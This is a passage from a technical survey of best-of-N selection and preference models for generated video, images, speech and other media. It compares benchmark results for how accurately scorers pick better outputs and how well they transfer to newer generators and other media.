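| Generator | Total | Video quality | Prompt match | Prompts with several objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid-Flow (FLUX) | 81.6 to 86.5 | 84.1 to 87.5 | 71.6 to 82.6 | 61.1 to 88.9 |
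| CogVideoX-5B | 81.6 to 84.4 | 82.8 to 84.3 | 77.0 to 84.8 | 62.1 to 84.5 |
| NOVA | 78.6 to 79.8 | 83.8 to 85.0 | 57.6 to 59.0 | 67.9 to 69.9 |

Selection most improved whether the right objects appeared, which is visible in a single frame. Smoothness of motion and flicker improved much less. Selection failed on some prompts. For "A person is clapping", for example, extra candidates didn't produce believable hand movements. NOVA, the smallest generator at 0.6 billion parameters, gained the least. The paper reports no human ratings of the selected clips, so these results show improvement only on VBench.

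Results were less favourable on a stricter test of motion. *Sampling headroom is not selection gain* (Jiang, Lu and Gao, 2026) used 192 scenes from Physics-IQ, a benchmark that tests whether a generated video continues a real scene in a physically correct way. Increasing the number of candidates from 4 to 16 raised the score of the best available clip by 9.2 points, but VideoReward and two measures based on the generator's own consistency did not reliably find the better clips.

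The next table gives average scores with four candidates. The last row shows a selector with privileged information about how the scene really continues.

| Selection | Wan2.2-5B | ABot-14B | Cosmos-Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate, no selection | 25.1 | 40.5 | 27.7 |
| VideoReward | 25.8 | 39.6 | 29.9 |
| Privileged information | 32.2 | 45.7 | 36.8 |

Selecting with VideoReward achieved little of the possible gain with Wan and made the result slightly worse with ABot. The annotators for its training data were asked to consider natural physical laws when judging motion, but a movement can look natural and still be wrong for the scene. Jiang and colleagues also derive the formula given earlier for converting correlation into gain. In their video data, the correlation between score and quality explained 63% of the variation in how much of the possible gain the scorers achieved.

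### Discarding candidates early and reusing rejected ones

Some generators produce frames in sequence, so a program can discard a poor video before finishing it. Tree-of-Frames, a method by Liu, Wang and colleagues, starts with several possible first frames and scores them for objects, colours and positions. It continues the most promising ones, scores the middle of the video mainly for motion, and checks the whole clip at the end. A language model splits the prompt into three descriptions, one for each stage.

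Tree-of-Frames reached about the same VBench scores as plain best-of-N with 31% to 35% of the computation. It doesn't suit diffusion models that denoise every frame at once. *Stream-T1* (2026) applies a similar search to streaming generators, which produce a video in short chunks and need only a few denoising steps for each.

He, Duan and colleagues' method from August 2026 instead repairs candidates that best-of-N would discard. A clip with poor motion may still have the right subject and setting, so starting again from noise wastes work. Their program takes these steps:

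1. Generate six clips and score each with VideoReward for picture, motion and prompt match.
2. Discard the two that match the prompt least.
3. Keep the two remaining clips with the better motion. Show a vision-language model four frames from each of the other two, and have it rewrite their prompts to address the fault.
4. Add a large amount of noise to the two weaker clips and denoise them again with the new prompts.
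5. Repeat the repair for picture quality with less noise, then return the clip with the highest total score.

Heavy noise lets the generator change motion and layout, while light noise mostly changes texture and detail. The procedure takes about 900 passes through the generator, compared with 1,000 for best-of-10. Scoring with VideoReward takes only about 1% of the computation.

The table compares methods on Wan2.1, a generator with 1.3 billion parameters. EvoSearch is an earlier method that adds noise to the best candidates and continues from there.

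| Method | Clips at the start | VBench total | VideoReward, picture | VideoReward, motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single clip | 1 | 0.8192 | 1.37 | 0.96 |
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 0.8294 | 1.45 | 1.12 |
| EvoSearch | 8 | 0.8190 | 1.46 | 1.10 |
| Repair and reuse | 6 | 0.8375 | 1.47 | 1.11 |

All three methods selected clips with VideoReward, so the last two columns show how well they raised the proxy score, not clip quality. EvoSearch raised both proxy scores about as much as the other methods, but its VBench total didn't improve. With repair, the small generator matched a single clip from the 14-billion-parameter version, which scored 0.8369, using about the same total computation. But with a budget of only four clips, plain best-of-N did better than repair.

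This is also the only one of these selection experiments with reported human comparisons. Twenty people each judged 20 pairs of clips without knowing which method had made which, giving 100 judgements for each of four comparisons.

| Alternative to the repaired clip | Repaired clip preferred | Tie | Alternative preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single clip, same generator | 75 | 11 | 14 |
| Best-of-10 | 68 | 14 | 18 |
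| EvoSearch | 85 | 3 | 12 |
| Single clip, 14-billion-parameter generator | 68 | 3 | 29 |

These figures are good evidence for the repair method, though they cover only 20 prompts. Part of the gain may come from the rewritten prompts, which plain best-of-N doesn't use.

The evidence for plain best-of-N is much weaker, because nobody compared its choices directly with single clips. A Bradley-Terry model that counts ties as half a win implies that people would prefer the best of 10 to a single clip about 58% of the time. The uncertainty range is roughly 41% to 73%, so these judgements don't establish that selection alone helped.

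### Speech and music

A speech generator can read the same sentence several times, and a scorer can predict each reading's mean opinion score, the average rating from 1 to 5 that listeners would give it. Speech recognition can also check each reading for missing or wrong words. Music has no equivalent check, so selection depends more on predicting what listeners will like.

Some generators now produce video and sound together. *Inference-Time Scaling for Joint Audio-Video Generation* (2026) treats best-of-N as the simplest baseline for them and studies how to combine several scorers. A joint candidate can have a good picture and clear sound but fail because the two are out of sync, which separate scores for picture and sound would not reflect. Accuracy on video doesn't show how well a scorer predicts listeners' preferences, so developers need listening tests to decide whether extra speech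 or music candidates are worth generating.

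## Transfer to other media and other generators

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often use a preference model on outputs unlike those it learned from. "Transfer" can then mean any of three claims:

- A preference model still works on outputs from generators newer than those in its training data.
- A preference model trained on one medium, such as pictures, works on another, such as video.
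- One preference model trained on several media is as accurate in each as a specialist.

A preference model's accuracy on a new medium is weak evidence of its accuracy on new generators. PickScore was trained only on pictures. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested it on pairs of short video clips, and it chose the better clip 76% of the time. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) tested it on pictures from recent generators, and it chose the better picture only 59% of the time.

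### Newer generators

Hu and colleagues' benchmark has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks. The pictures in its text-to-image task come from generators such as GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4 and FLUX. Nine judge models first compared each pair in both orders, and the team discarded pairs on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. Three professional annotators then judged the rest, and the team dropped pairs with strong disagreement or no clear winner. The annotators agreed on 95.3% of the remaining picture pairs, far above the agreement rates in earlier tests, because the team had already removed the contested pairs.

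The table compares the new results with accuracies reported earlier. HPDv3 is the test set that accompanied HPSv3.

| Preference model | Own test | HPDv3 | Multimodal RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward (2023) | 65.1% | 58.6% | 54.0% |
| PickScore (2023) | 70.5% | 65.6% | 58.6% |
| HPSv3 (2025) | 76.9% | 76.9% | 60.2% |

*AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) helps to check whether the new benchmark is simply harder for every scorer, because it tested HPSv3 and a general vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on both HPSv3's test set and the new benchmark. HPSv3 fell from 74.0% on its own test set to 59.4% on the new benchmark, while Qwen3-VL-8B went from 60.4% to 59.4%. HPSv3 therefore lost its whole advantage over the general model on unfamiliar pictures.

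Better generators can also lower accuracy without making the scorer's errors any larger. A weak generator's candidates often differ in obvious ways, such as a missing object or an extra limb. When nearly every candidate avoids these faults, the scorer has to rank them on smaller differences. If quality and scoring error both have a standard deviation of 1, pairwise accuracy under the normal model is 75%. If a new generator halves the spread in quality and the errors stay the same size, accuracy falls to 65%, and the gain from best-of-16 falls from 1.25 to 0.40 on the original quality scale.

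Best-of-N always involves close comparisons, because all its candidates come from one generator. In Hu and colleagues' text-to-image task, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 79.7% of pairs from different generators but only 70.4% of pairs from the same one. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 71.0% and 59.1%. The paper doesn't give this breakdown for preference models.

A scorer needs new ratings if it fails because the outputs are unlike those it was trained on, but if the outputs are too close in quality for it to distinguish, a more discerning scorer is needed. Unfamiliarity seems the more likely reason VideoScore failed on newer clips, because VideoReward could still tell them apart. Results also depended on the generator in text, where the same preference model selected good programs from one generator and bad ones from another.

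Kao and colleagues tried replacing the learned score with written rules. A vision-language model explained the choice in each of 256 human comparisons and turned its explanations into general rules. A judge model then estimated the probability that a picture met each rule, and a regression weighted the rules and removed redundant ones. The program repeated the process, writing new rules for the comparisons it had ranked wrongly.

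With Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, the rules reached 62.5% on the new benchmark, about three points above HPSv3, although HPSv3 led by ten points on its own test set. Rules learned from PickScore's older comparisons reached 62.4%. Written rules may stay accurate for longer than learned scores, but a lead of three points on 1,000 pairs could be chance. The rules also solved the problem of ties in best-of-N. When the same judge graded pictures separately without them, it gave so many equal grades that it picked the better picture outright only 26.5% of the time.

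### From pictures to video

*VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) divides human preference into yes-or-no questions, 61 for pictures and 64 for video. Annotators placed each item on scales such as "very clear" to "completely blurry", and the team converted their choices into answers to questions such as "Is the image clear?" The data cover 48,000 pictures and 33,000 clips, with about 5 million answers. The team used the same method for both media but trained a separate vision-language model for each to answer the questions.

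The score is the sum of the weights of all questions answered "yes". The team fitted these weights to 44,000 human comparisons of pictures and 1,795 of clips, using the Bradley-Terry model. Because many questions overlap, some weights came out negative, so a desirable feature would have lowered the score. The team set these weights to zero and refitted the others. The table shows the five largest weights for each medium.

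| Pictures | Weight | Video | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows what the prompt describes | 2.354 | Doesn't completely fail the prompt | 1.142 |
| Not empty | 0.583 | Meets every requirement in the prompt | 0.954 |
| Not monotonous | 0.211 | Completely realistic movement | 0.439 |
| Prominent main subject | 0.131 | Very refined details | 0.429 |
| Not fragmented | 0.115 | Belongs to the physical world | 0.394 |

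Suppose clip A meets every requirement in the prompt but moves unrealistically, while clip B moves realistically but meets only 60% to 80% of the requirements. If the other answers are the same, A gains 1.206 over B for prompt match and loses 0.439 for movement. That leaves A ahead by 0.767, so people should prefer it about 68% of the time.

Questions about the prompt have a combined weight of about 2.35 in each medium, which is half of the total for pictures and 37% for video. Another 23% of the video weight goes to questions that require more than one frame to answer, such as whether shapes remain stable. None of the weight goes to how much objects move, so the score does little to discourage nearly motionless clips. These shares are only a rough guide to importance, because a question affects selection only when its answer differs between candidates.

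Xu and colleagues compared VisionReward with VideoScore and with scorers trained on images. The table gives pairwise accuracy without ties. MonetBench is the team's own benchmark.

| Scorer | Pictures, HPDv2 | Pictures, MonetBench | Clips up to 2 seconds, GenAI-Bench | Clips up to 6 seconds, MonetBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 74.0% | 56.5% | 72.1% | 58.4% |
| PickScore | 79.8% | 57.6% | 75.4% | 61.6% |
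| HPSv2 | 83.3% | 55.6% | 73.0% | 62.5% |
| VideoScore | 76.8% | 52.5% | 71.4% | 54.9% |
| VisionReward | 81.7% | 59.5% | 74.4% | 72.1% |

On the short clips, the image scorers did about as well as VisionReward. On the longer clips, VisionReward was 22.1 points above chance and the next best scorer was 12.5. The team concludes that the other scorers have difficulty with the changing content of longer videos.

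VisionReward clearly led on the longer clips, but the results don't isolate the effect of length. The second-best scorer on those clips was HPSv2, an image scorer, which beat VideoScore even though VideoScore was trained on video. The image scorers also lost 18 to 28 points between the two sets of pictures, although pictures have no duration. The longer clips came from the same three generators that supplied VisionReward's training clips. In the earlier comparison of video scorers, VisionReward was less accurate than VideoReward on clips from newer generators. A better test of length would compare the same videos at two and six seconds.

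### Judging text and judging generated media

Jin and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment. They trained the same open model, MiniCPM-o-2.6, on different kinds of comparisons and tested each version on their own benchmark of 3,725 human-labelled pairs, which covers text, pictures, video, sound and 3D objects. Each pair comes with a written criterion, such as whether the beer in an edited picture has visible foam. The table shows accuracy without ties, with a column for each kind of training data.

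| Outputs judged | Text answers | Text answers about pictures | Generated pictures and video | All of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers | 85.3% | 85.8% | 59.8% | 85.8% |
| Text about pictures | 67.2% | 73.7% | 55.4% | 72.8% |
| Text about video | 76.8% | 77.9% | 59.7% | 79.5% |
| Text about sound | 74.6% | 74.3% | 63.5% | 75.5% |
| Generated pictures | 51.5% | 47.6% | 67.8% | 67.1% |
| Generated video | 49.8% | 54.9% | 73.6% | 72.8% |
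| Generated sound | 58.1% | 63.6% | 58.8% | 66.4% |
| Generated 3D objects | 56.1% | 58.0% | 77.3% | 77.7% |
| Edited pictures | 59.9% | 61.4% | 65.7% | 65.7% |

The main divide is between judging text and judging generated media. A model trained only on text comparisons judged text about video and sound well but did little better than guessing on generated pictures and video. Training on generated pictures and video carried over to 3D objects, which the model received as pictures from several angles. It carried over poorly to text answers, even those about pictures.

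Zhang and colleagues studied transfer between text and images while developing BaseReward, which scores text answers to questions about images. Training on 63,000 text-only comparisons gave an average accuracy of 71.5% on three benchmarks with images. The best set of comparisons with images gave 74.0%, while another, with 2 million pairs, gave only 64.0%. The text data helped most with maths and safety. In detecting claims that the image didn't support, models trained on text alone scored 58% to 63%, while those trained on the three strongest image sets scored 78% to 96%.

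Adding training data with images to the text data didn't improve results on two text-only benchmarks, and language models without vision did better after training on the same text. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend a separate preference model for text, with a program that chooses between the two models according to the input.

### One preference model for several media

In Jin and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on everything came within one point of the best narrower version on every task and beat them all on generated sound, so combining the training data lost little accuracy. But a specialist model with different data or a different design can still be more accurate. The next table compares the combined model with UnifiedReward, a 2025 preference model for pictures, video and text about them, and with HPSv2. The last column gives the best result from any general judge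 model, which may be a different model in each row.

| Outputs judged | Omni-Reward | UnifiedReward | HPSv2 | Best judge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers | 85.8% | 68.6% | 49.2% | 88.3% |
| Text about pictures | 72.8% | 59.8% | 55.1% | 76.3% |
| Text about video | 79.5% | 79.5% | 51.6% | 80.5% |
| Text about sound | 75.5% | – | – | 71.0% |
| Generated pictures | 67.1% | 68.9% | 73.7% | 72.8% |
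| Generated video | 72.8% | 79.8% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
| Generated sound | 66.4% | – | – | 60.9% |
| Generated 3D objects | 77.7% | 68.6% | 70.5% | 79.2% |
| Edited pictures | 65.7% | 46.9% | 60.9% | 73.9% |

HPSv2 was the most accurate on pictures, though some of the test pictures came from HPDv2, the data set made for it. UnifiedReward did best on video but no better than guessing on edited pictures. On Hu and colleagues' text-to-image task, it scored 59.8%, close to the 60.2% scored by HPSv3, a newer specialist.

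General judge models did better than the specialists on that benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy ranged from 74% to 80% across the four tasks, which also include image editing, answers that mix text with pictures, and reasoning about images. GPT-5 scored 70% to 74%, and Qwen3-VL-32B scored 57% to 71%.

Size explains part of this advantage. On edits of a single picture, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model without specialist training scored 57.8%, and EditReward, a specialist built on it, scored 67.2%. The larger Qwen3-VL-32B, also without specialist training, scored 66.4%, and GPT-5 scored 74.3%. The type of edit matters too. The supplement to *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026) reports that judges agreed with people more often on text-based edits (54% to 83% for changes to text) than on general edits (49% to 72%).

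Training can also improve one judge across several tasks. *MJ1* (2026) reports a trained judge with 3 billion active parameters that averaged 77.0% on the four tasks, compared with 76.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. Specialists are still in use. *RubricRM* (2026) trains separate models for image generation and image editing. *Think Before You Score* (2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter model that beat every specialist it was compared with on the text-to-image task.

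A judge that handles several media can also be biased towards one of them. In the reasoning task, some pairs compared a text-only answer with one that included images. GPT-5 chose correctly 88.2% of the time when the better answer included images, but only 38.9% of the time when the better answer was text-only. Best-of-N with such a judge would tend to return answers with images even when a text-only answer was better.

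Hu and colleagues also tested whether a judge model's accuracy on their benchmark predicts how well it selects outputs. Seven judge models each chose among eight candidates in knockout tournaments, with two generators for each of the four tasks. The correlation between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the selected outputs was above 0.8 in every case. With GPT-5 as the judge, FLUX's score on a test of how well images match their prompts rose from 73% to 79%.

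With only seven judges, a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% interval from about 0.12 to 0.97. The repeated result is encouraging, but all eight correlations use the same judges, so they aren't independent. The experiment also left out specialist preference models and graded the selected outputs with each test's own measures, so it doesn't show how well HPSv3 or UnifiedReward would select pictures for people.

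### What carries over and what doesn't

Prompt match is the quality most likely to carry over between media. It has the largest fitted weight for both pictures and video, and image scorers rank short clips well. One explanation, inferred rather than measured, is that image scorers succeed on video because they recognise the right objects. This fits Video-T1, where selection improved the presence of requested objects much more than smoothness of motion. Prompt match may carry over less well to new generators, since SoliReward was much less accurate on it than on physical faults when scoring unfamiliar clips.

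A scorer that rates frames separately and averages the results can't measure motion, because shuffling the frames would leave the score unchanged. It is still unknown how much this reduces accuracy on longer clips, because VisionReward's comparison changed the generators and prompts as well as the length.

Jin and colleagues found some transfer to sound. Their combined model chose the better clip 66.4% of the time, although its training data contained no generated sound. All the clips came from one generator, and the model was given written criteria describing what to listen for. No one has tested whether a scorer could judge how natural a voice sounds or how enjoyable a melody is without such criteria.

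The evidence on whether taste transfers between media is mostly indirect. In VisionReward, questions about beautiful lighting have no weight for pictures but a combined weight of 0.23 for video, which suggests that people value such lighting differently in the two media. But the two sets of weights come from different comparisons, so the difference could also reflect the data. A direct test would be to have the same people rate pictures and video clips, then check whether a model of their taste in one medium predicts their choices in the other.
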